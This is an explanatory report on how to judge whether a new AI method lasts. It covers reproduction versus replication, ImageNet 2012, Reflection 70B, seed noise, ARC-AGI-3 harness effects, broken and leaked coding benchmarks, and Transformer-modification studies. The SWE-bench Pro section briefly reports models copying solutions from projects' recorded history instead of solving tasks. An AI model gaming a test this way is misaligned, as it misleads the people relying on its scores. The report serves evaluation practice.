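# How to tell a lasting shift in AI methods from a one-off result

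## What it means for an AI method to last

Much of the progress in artificial intelligence comes from new methods, which are reusable ways of training a model or having it reason. A method is distinct from a model, which is one trained system, and from a score, which is one measurement of one system. New methods usually reach the public in a paper or company announcement with a headline number, such as the share of test problems a model solved. A few change how nearly everyone in the field builds systems, but many others have little lasting effect, and it can be hard to tell on the day of the announcement which methods will last.

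### The vocabulary of an announcement

Most current methods concern language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of writing and picks up most of its general knowledge. In post-training, developers make the model useful, for example by training it further on worked examples or on people's ratings of its answers.

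Post-training often includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a reward signal grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make behaviour that earns high grades more likely. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A user can ask for those steps in the prompt, or a developer can train the model to produce them. Developers of the "reasoning models" that have appeared since late 2024 do this with reinforcement learning.

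Suppose a laboratory announces a new post-training method with a score of 70% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 64% for its previous method. The problem set and the rule for scoring answers together form a benchmark. The older method is the baseline, and the six-point gain means little if the laboratory put less care into running the baseline than into running the new method. The score also depends on chance, through the model's starting values, the order of the training examples and the sampling of words in each answer. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and a different seed might give 67% instead of 70%. To find out which part of a system produced the gain, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove one component and measure how much of the gain disappears.

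In this report, reproduction means getting the same number again from the original authors' model, code or data, and replication means that another group gets the claimed effect in its own implementation. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) notes that scientists often use the words interchangeably even where the difference is crucial. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020, and under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, a reproduced result is one that a different team gets with the same experimental setup. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) treats writing one's own code as the mark of replicability, whereas *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) says that a team that reimplements the same experiment has achieved "independent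 reproducibility". A reader who sees either word therefore has to check what the second team did.

The distinction matters because rerunning code and replicating a method catch different faults. Running the same code on the same data is more likely to produce the same result, but it also repeats any error or bias in the code or data, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out. If benchmark answers had leaked into the laboratory's training data, for instance, a rerun would return the same inflated 70%. A replication has a better chance of exposing the fault, but it requires rebuilding the method from scratch.

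### Three claims in one number

Accepting the imagined announcement means believing that the score is real, that the named method caused it, and that the method will change what other people do. Each claim needs different evidence, so good reason to accept one may not be good reason to accept the next.

A new method's scores can be accurate even when the explanation for them is doubtful, as happened in image recognition. Through the 2010s, researchers compared new designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bello, Fedus and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) that new designs often arrived together with better training procedures, and that their inventors sometimes compared them with older designs trained in the old way. To separate the two effects, the team updated ResNet, a network design from 2015, step by step. Better training alone raised the share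 of test images labelled correctly from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small design changes then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. The updated ResNets roughly matched the accuracy of EfficientNets, a popular newer family, and were 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips. This suggests that the EfficientNet scores were sound but the design had probably received too much of the credit for them.

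The same experiment shows that ablations can mislead, because how much a component contributes depends on the other components and settings. Longer training lowered accuracy by half a point when the team first added it, and helped only alongside techniques that stop a network from memorising its training images. One of those techniques, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), also lowered accuracy until the team changed another setting. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the steps of 0.2 or 0.3 points deserve little weight, unlike the three-point total.

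A method can also produce a real gain without changing the field much. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, recall that deep neural networks built by Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland won four computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012. Most of the field carried on as before. Ten days after that period ended, another deep network won the ImageNet contest, and the field shifted to deep networks within two years. Dotan and Milli trace the difference partly to the size of the test. ImageNet's 2010 contest had 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest of the time, had 20 categories and under 20,000 images. A win on ImageNet persuaded people that the method would work elsewhere. The influence of a result depends on where it happens as well as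 on its size, so it is hard to predict from the score.

### Four senses of "lasting"

The claim that a method will last is imprecise, because a method can last in several ways. Developers may keep using it in one generation of models after another. Developers other than its inventors may use it on tasks other than the one in the announcement. The gain may hold as models, data and computation grow. Or the original version may fall out of use while parts of it remain in later methods.

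Fisher vectors show that a method can keep performing well while most people move to another. This older technique summarises the local features of an image as a long list of numbers, which a simple classifier then sorts. According to the ImageNet organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), methods that used Fisher vectors performed strongly in every edition from 2010 to 2014. Over the same years, most entrants moved to neural networks. Fisher vectors could still improve results when combined with a neural network. In ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, the official table for that year's contest, an Oxford team had an error rate of 23.1% with a layered Fisher-vector system, 17.7% with a neural network, and 15.2% with the two combined.

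Small-scale results, good or bad, can fail to hold at larger scale. The EfficientNet designers proposed a rule for enlarging networks that they had extrapolated from small models. Bello and colleagues trained networks of many sizes for the full duration and found the rule suboptimal, even for EfficientNets. The networks had breadth, but part of the method behind them did not hold up at larger scale. A small trial can also reject a method that would do well with more data. Dotan and Milli describe pairs of models whose performance curves cross, with one better on small data sets and the other on large ones. Deep learning typically needs a lot of data, so a small trial could well have rejected it.

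### The 2012 ImageNet result

Nearly every sign pointed the same way in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants in the contest, which ran annually from 2010 to 2017, had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, under the team name SuperVision, entered a deep convolutional neural network that later became known as AlexNet. Such a network applies many layers of small learned filters across the whole image, so it learns its features from raw pixels, while the leading rivals relied on features that people had designed by hand. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, and training took about a week on two graphics processors.

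In ImageNet's official results, the Toronto entry had an error rate of 16.4%, which was 9.8 percentage points lower than the 26.2% of the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI. A second Toronto entry reached 15.3%, but it used extra training images, so comparing it with Tokyo's 26.2% overstates the like-for-like margin by about a point. The next four teams behind Toronto were within 3.4 points of one another.

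The organisers also resampled the test set many times to check how much luck in the choice of images could matter, and obtained 99.9% intervals of 16.0–16.8% for Toronto and 25.7–26.7% for Tokyo. Those intervals leave out the variation that comes from retraining with a new seed, but that variation would have to be implausibly large to close a gap of almost ten points. In a later analysis by ImageNet, the Toronto system beat Tokyo's in nearly every category, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones. It also won the contest's localisation task, in which a system has to mark where the object is, with an error rate of 34.2% against 50.0% for the best rival.

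The entries that followed are the better evidence of a shift. The table lists the two teams with the lowest error rates each year, counting only entries that used the supplied training data. The organisers changed the list of categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, then kept it fixed.

| Year | Winner | Runner-up | Teams using deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, 28.2% | XRCE, 33.6% | none |
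| 2011 | XRCE, 25.8% | UvA, 31.0% | none |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet), 16.4% | ISI, 26.2% | one |
| 2013 | Clarifai, 11.7% | NUS, 13.0% | the vast majority |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, 6.7% | VGG, 7.3% | almost all |

The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined. Several started from AlexNet. Adobe's team described its algorithm as based on the AlexNet paper, and a group from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities used AlexNet as its baseline.

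A team at Berkeley provided more useful evidence about the cause by rebuilding the network in its own software, following the published design and training procedure. It entered the result under the name "decaf". Its single network had an error rate of 19.2%. Toronto's 16.4% came from averaging several networks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The Berkeley team estimated that its network was one percentage point worse on a like-for-like comparison, and attributed the gap to a colour-manipulation step it had left out. It then released the code. Within about a year of the original win, ImageNet's results page therefore included a replication, in the sense of an independent implementation by another group.

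Convolutional networks took a little longer to spread to other tasks. In object detection, which means finding every object of certain kinds in a picture, the 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the detections. The 2014 ImageNet tables show convolutional networks leading that task as well. The winning score nearly doubled, from 22.6% to 43.9%, although the 2014 winner also had more training data.

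By then AlexNet was no longer competitive. GoogLeNet and VGG had replaced it with different, much deeper designs and cut the error rate from 16.4% to 6.7% on the same data set. AlexNet's components lasted longer. VGG used the same simple, fast-training type of artificial neuron. Clarifai used dropout, which the Toronto team had called "recently-developed" in 2012, and Bello and colleagues still included it in their training recipe in 2021. Convolutional networks were older than AlexNet, though LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, whom Dotan and Milli quote, later wrote that mainstream computer vision had "largely forsaken" them before the contest.

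Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet changed what researchers counted as a good test, so they object to reading all this as one method simply proving itself better. After 2012 the field began judging methods on large data sets with plenty of computation, where deep learning does best, and gave less weight to privacy, energy use or performance on small data. They cite an OpenAI estimate that the computation used for leading results doubled roughly every three and a half months after 2012, compared with every two years before.

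This is a fair point about the word "better". It weakens the claim that the method lasted less, because a method that draws the field's tests towards its own strengths has changed what other researchers do. But even in a case as clear as this one, adoption and later benchmark scores are not fully independent pieces of evidence.

### Who has to decide, and on what evidence

Few announcements since have come with a ten-point margin, so people usually have to judge them without one. Researchers deciding what to build on can usually change course after losing some months. A developer who commits a large training run to a method cannot get the computation back. Forecasters need to know whether a jump in scores belongs in the trend. Regulators need to know whether a rule written around today's training methods will still fit the systems it is meant to govern.

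People disagree about what evidence should settle whether an AI method is lasting. Some think a reported score deserves no further attention until outsiders can reproduce it. Others want an independent group to replicate the result, giving the new method and the old one the same data, computation and evaluation. A stricter standard is that the gain must hold against a baseline tuned as carefully as the new method, and must continue to hold at larger scale. Still others judge by adoption, and count a method as lasting when developers other than its inventors use it in models they release or rely on.

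## The view that a reported score must first be reproducible

People who put reproducibility first argue that someone else should reproduce a score before anyone asks what caused the gain or whether to build on it, because until then nobody knows that there is a gain. Checking the score also takes fewer resources than any other test, because it needs only a finished model and no new training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, add that evaluations nobody can reproduce mislead developers about what to adopt and researchers about what to study next.

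The language model Reflection 70B, as released, failed this check. Matt Shumer, who ran a startup called HyperWrite, announced it on 5 September 2024 as the world's best open-source model. He had further trained Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released for others to build on, using "reflection tuning", in which a model checks its answer for mistakes before giving it. Outsiders tried the released model within days and could not get the announced scores. The Decoder (2024) reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and mixed several models together, and he gave a few people private access to another version.

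About a month after the announcement Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem. He blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some of the scores. VentureBeat (2024) set his new measurements beside the original claims:

| Benchmark | Announced | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
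| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |

The second column comes from Chaudhary himself, and some sceptics noted that he had had a month to train a new model. The bug also doesn't explain why the first public version did worse than plain Llama. The only explanation for that is Shumer's account of a bad upload. But Chaudhary released the model, training data and code, which finally let other people check. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, was pleased that so many outsiders had demanded this at once. "That is science acting correctly," she said in a panel discussion published by IBM.

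### How much a score moves by chance

An honest laboratory can also publish a score that nobody reproduces, because a single run can be lucky. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much luck matters using nine openly available reasoning models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Every model took each of three mathematics tests 20 times, with a new random seed each time. Two of the tests were small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions from an American school competition, and AMC 2023 has 40 similar ones. The third test has 500 questions.

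The team put the standard deviation across seeds, roughly how far a typical run falls from the average, at 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the two small tests. The top of that range looks too high. If a model's answers to different questions vary independently, the standard deviation on a 30-question test cannot exceed 9.1 points, and most of the deviations in the team's results table for small tests lie between 2 and 9. The 15 may be the gap between a model's best and worst runs. But even a standard deviation of 5 points is large when a paper reports a 5-point gain from a single run.

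Most of this follows from the size of the test. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets 30% right, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8.4 points. The score from one run typically differs by about that much from the model's average over a very large supply of similar questions. It varies because the model solves some questions on one attempt and misses them on the next, and because a different set of 30 questions might have suited the model better or worse.

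Repeating the test reduces only the luck that varies from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, close to the 4.8 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that averaged 28.7%. Variances, which are the squares of standard deviations, add up. The total variance here is about 70, with 25 from the runs and 45 from the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs reduces the 25 to 2.5 but leaves the 45 unchanged.

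| Typical error, in points | One run, 30 questions | Ten runs, same 30 questions | One run, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From run to run | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| From the choice of questions | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Both together | 8.4 | 6.9 | 2.6 |

The last two columns need the same number of answers from the model, but the longer test gives a much better estimate of its general ability. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests. This is sensible for comparing two models, because both answer the same questions, so part of the luck in choosing those questions cancels out. With one run each, the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a six-point gain like the one in the imagined announcement could easily be chance. With ten runs each, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2, and six points would be good evidence that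 the new model does better on those 30 questions.

A method that reproducibly does better on one set of questions might still not do better on others. The small DeepSeek model averaged 22.3% over ten runs on the 2025 edition of AIME, six points below its average on the 2024 edition. More runs would not show whether the 2025 questions were harder in general, suited this model less, or were too recent to appear in its training data.

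Test settings can also change the average. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, and changing it moved the averages by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which excludes the least likely words, moved them by up to 8. Developers of reasoning models had not agreed on standard settings. Among the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, reported temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the number of attempts used to calculate a score ranged from 1 to 64. Some developers cut answers off at about 3,000 tokens (fragments of words), while most allowed 32,768. A tight limit lowers scores because the model runs out of room before it reaches an answer.

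The choice of computer also made a difference. The team ran the same models on five computing clusters, and the scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Seed noise probably explains part of that. If each score was a ten-run average, chance alone would typically put the best and worst of five clusters about four points apart. The rest is plausibly a hardware effect, since small differences in how chips do arithmetic can lead a model to choose a different word, which may change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

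Evaluation software had a smaller effect. The team compared two popular packages, which can differ in how they word the prompt and extract the final answer. One model scored 26.6% with both, and another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. The team describes such differences as generally one or two points. The second model's gap of 4.5 points is well above that, although each figure averages only three runs.

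### What the harness adds

For models that act over many steps, the harness can matter much more than this. A harness is the software that gives a model a benchmark's tasks, manages its memory and tools, and scores its answers. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

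In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's new flagship model, with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record of a game when it grows too long. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

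OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

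Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Many readers never learned that there were two harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points rather than 92. That is still a very large improvement, but 37 points of the advertised gap came from changing the test conditions.

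ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which test conditions to use. OpenAI recommends the settings in its own products because they best match how people use the models. It also benefits from the higher score those settings produce. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same plain interface, which it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to handle. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. Without the label, someone trying to reproduce "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could be off by 37 points without making a mistake.

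Smaller discrepancies are routine. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that OpenAI had changed several of the scores after publishing it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the scaffold (or harness) and the run.

### Faulty and leaked tests

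A reproducible score can still be wrong if the test has errors. In 2026, developers learned that this was true of two of the most popular programming benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug that volunteers reported and fixed in open-source software. The model gets the bug report and the unfixed code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from an older one.

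OpenAI audited the benchmark again in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned. For example, one hidden test looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a working repair failed if it used any other name. Other tests checked for features the task had not asked for.

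Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the set. If all the others are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

OpenAI also found contamination, which means that benchmark questions or answers were in a model's training data. The tasks and their solutions came from public websites, where AI developers collect much of their training text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

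To see how far the problem went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or exact details of it for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI added a check for that. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had been exposed to some of the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how many points each gained as a result, so nobody can subtract the effect from their scores.

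OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

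The best pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Models can pass broken tasks because some tests are so lax that they accept unfinished repairs, though others reject correct ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history instead of solving the tasks.

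Keeping the questions private protects against leaks but not against errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the group corrected 135 problems in June and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar.

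Errors in a test's answer key lower the scores of old and new methods alike, so a comparison between them can still be valid even when the scores are wrong. Contamination is a greater threat to comparisons, because models trained at different times on different data will have seen different amounts of the test.

### What a reproducible score leaves open

Critics object that a reproducible score may still reveal nothing about the method. The history of SWE-bench Pro supports them. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how CAIS checked its test setup by first reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This was good practice and confirmed that the two organisations were measuring the same thing, but it could not reveal that nearly a third of the tasks were broken.

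Reproducing a score also doesn't identify the cause of a gain. OpenAI's launch announcement credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as its users intend). Anyone with access could rerun the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but the results would not show which of these mattered. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published reinforcement-learning methods, they had to go beyond checking scores and compare each trained model with the one it started from.

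People who insist on reproducibility can accept all this, since they ask for it only as a first step. They have more trouble answering the opposite worry, that they will dismiss a real advance because its first score could not be reproduced. Something close to this happened with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that on 100 non-public puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, the latter at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle.

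OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April, and it scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and other products, and that it had less computation available when answering. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said it had not directly trained the public model on them. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each difference contributed to the drop.

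An outside organisation had measured the preview's score of 75.7%, but no customer could ever get that score, and a developer who planned a product around it would have been disappointed. Ignoring the result for that reason would have been a worse mistake. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, had scored 5% on the same benchmark, and ARC Prize put the usual ceiling for models that write out a single chain of thought at about 30%. Even the public o3 scored far above both, so the jump was still there, though smaller than the preview's.

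Reflection 70B is a weaker case for the objection. Chaudhary still maintained that "the approach explored has merit", and the broad idea of having a model examine its reasoning before it answers later did well. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in the same month as Reflection. But o1's success does not show that Shumer's version of the idea works, because the only evidence for that version was a set of scores that outsiders could not reproduce. The failed reproduction does not show that reflection tuning doesn't work either, so the method remains untested.

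So a failed reproduction is a good reason to discard a score, but not the method behind it. When a system is not public, an independent organisation's measurement is a reasonable substitute for reproduction if the organisation publishes the test conditions. ARC Prize's first report on o3 gave the number of attempts, the estimated cost and the training on public puzzles, so a careful reader could have guessed in December that a cheaper public version would score lower.

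### What a report has to state

An outsider who wants to check a score needs to know at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, and whether other people can use it.
- The version of the benchmark, the number of questions, and how the testers counted questions that the model failed to answer.
- The harness, including its code, the wording of the prompt, the tools, and what the model could remember between steps.
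- The temperature and top_p, the limit on answer length, the number of attempts per question and the cost.
- The hardware and software versions.
- The number of runs with different seeds, with the average and the standard deviation.
- Any benchmark material in the training data, and whether the developer had access to the questions.

The treatment of unanswered questions can greatly change a score. At its high reasoning setting, the public o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize refused to put that score on its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered first were mostly the easier ones. At the medium setting, the model answered 93 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong.

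Hochlehnert and colleagues also ask testers to release the model's full outputs and to package their software so that others can run exactly the same thing. They advise accepting any mathematically equivalent answer when grading, since a program that looks for an exact string can reward a model merely for its formatting.

Epoch's page for FrontierMath shows how detailed a good description can be. It gives the full prompt, the limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and the point at which the model must submit an answer (660,000 tokens). It lists the version number of every mathematical software library the model may use, and a changelog records how many problems changed in June 2026. It also discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

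Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems, because publishing the rest would risk the contamination that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable. Outsiders can run the public problems to confirm that the procedure works as described, but they have to rely on Epoch for the score on the private ones.

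## The view that a method must survive replication under equal conditions

A new system often differs from its baseline in more than the method, as happened with the image-recognition designs of the 2010s, so reproducing both scores doesn't show what caused the gain. People who favour controlled comparison want an independent team to build both systems in the same software, train them on the same data with the same amount of computation, and change only the method. If the gain disappears, something else probably caused it.

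The best-known tests of this kind concern the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every word draw information from other words, then a feed-forward step processes each word separately. Normalisation keeps the network's numbers in a stable range, and residual connections add each step's input to its output, so that information can bypass the step. Researchers have proposed changes to all of these parts.

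### Forty modifications in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many modifications to the Transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt more than 40 modifications in one Google codebase and compared each with an ordinary Transformer of 223 million parameters. They trained every model on about 34 billion tokens of text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarising and question answering. They also trained a separate set of models from scratch to translate English into German. They kept the training settings almost entirely fixed and in most cases matched either parameter count or computation.

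Most of the changes did not help. Of the 51 variants in the main results table, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the ordinary Transformer. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Nine of those 15 had more parameters, ran more slowly, or both. The other six were small changes with neither drawback. Five were versions of a gate that controls how much of a signal passes through the feed-forward step, and the sixth was a simpler form of normalisation called RMS norm.

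Several of the larger improvements came from methods that researchers had developed in the same codebase. Those methods may rely on details of that software, or their inventors may have adjusted them to suit it. Either way, a developer using different software has less reason to expect the same gain.

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for the poor results. Their codebase might be unusual, but one of the Transformer's inventors had written its Transformer code, and other teams had got leading results with it. Their tasks might be unrepresentative, but they covered most of the common uses. Some methods might have needed different settings, which the team tested on one method. The team might also have built some methods incorrectly, so it asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, all saying it was right, which leaves most of the modifications unchecked.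 The fifth explanation, which the team thought the most plausible, was that these modifications often don't carry over to other software and tasks.

The paper ends with four recommendations for anyone proposing a modification:

- Try it in several unrelated codebases.
- Test it on a wide variety of tasks.
- Keep the settings fixed as far as possible, or measure how much the result depends on them.
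- Report the average and standard deviation of several runs instead of the best one.

### The same test on newer methods

Five years later, a team at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose modifications that had a published evaluation on a model with at least half a billion parameters. They tested 19 modifications; the paper's count of 20 methods includes the unmodified baseline. That baseline is a standard design in the style of Meta's Llama models, with RMS norm and SwiGLU, one of the gates that had done well in 2021.

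Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 23 billion tokens. (Multiplying the stated number of steps by the stated tokens per step gives 46 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong, but every model got the same amount.) All the models saw the same text and used the same training settings, and the computation per step differed by at most 0.13%. The team scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, and treated these scores as the main result because models with similar losses can differ widely in what they can do.

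To find out how much scores vary by chance, the team trained the baseline three times with different seeds. The average scores were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The team counted a modification as nominally better or worse if its score differed from the baseline's mean by more than two standard deviations, and 12 of the 19 modifications met that threshold.

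| Modification | What it changes | Points gained or lost, 1.2 billion parameters | Points gained or lost, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets weak attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises after the feed-forward step | +0.67 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the values that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after every step | +0.51 | +0.99 |
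| ReLU² | Replaces the gated feed-forward step | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Reduces attention to distracting words | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one attention pattern from another | −0.50 | not tested |
| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.91 | not tested |
| Hyper-connections | Adds a parallel channel between layers | −2.03 | training failed |
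| Attention residuals | Lets layers choose among earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention for the length of the text | −6.21 | training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | Weights each word independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The other seven were within the noise. After correcting for the number of tests, the team still counted two of the six improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, as significant.

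It then trained 13 of the designs, including the baseline, at 3 billion parameters with the same settings. HybridNorm broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. All three seeds failed in that window, so bad luck is an unlikely cause. The probable cause is a known weakness of networks that normalise after a step. Variation in their internal signals grows from layer to layer, and the larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one. Of the two modifications that had passed the correction, only Softpick survived.

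Seven modifications that looked neutral or promising at 1.2 billion parameters finished training at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. That is encouraging, but all seven were compared with the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first of the seven to sixth and a combination of QK-Norm with another gate, which was within the noise at the smaller size, coming first. With only seven methods and one run each, the new ranking may be mostly chance.

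### Why Sigmoid Attention failed

Sigmoid Attention's accuracy was a third lower than the baseline's, although its loss on held-out text was only 2.4% higher (2.547 against 2.489). Someone who looked only at the loss would have called it slightly worse.

In ordinary attention, the model gives every available word a relevance score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Raising one word's weight therefore lowers the others, and one word can take nearly all the weight. Sigmoid Attention instead converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues then divided each number by the length of the text, which was 1,024 tokens. They report that the resulting attention was too diffuse to pick out a single word.

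Their formula may explain this. After the division, no word can have a weight above 1/1,024, however relevant it is. The model can still give more weight to one word than to the others, but that word's signal has about a thousandth of its usual strength unless another part of the network learns to amplify it. This problem comes from the formula, so a version of Sigmoid Attention with different scaling might do better.

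The damage was greatest on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage and often needs to find a particular word earlier in the text. Accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. Loss is an average over every token in ordinary text, and most tokens can probably be predicted without such a precise search, so a model that can't look up a particular word can still have a respectable loss.

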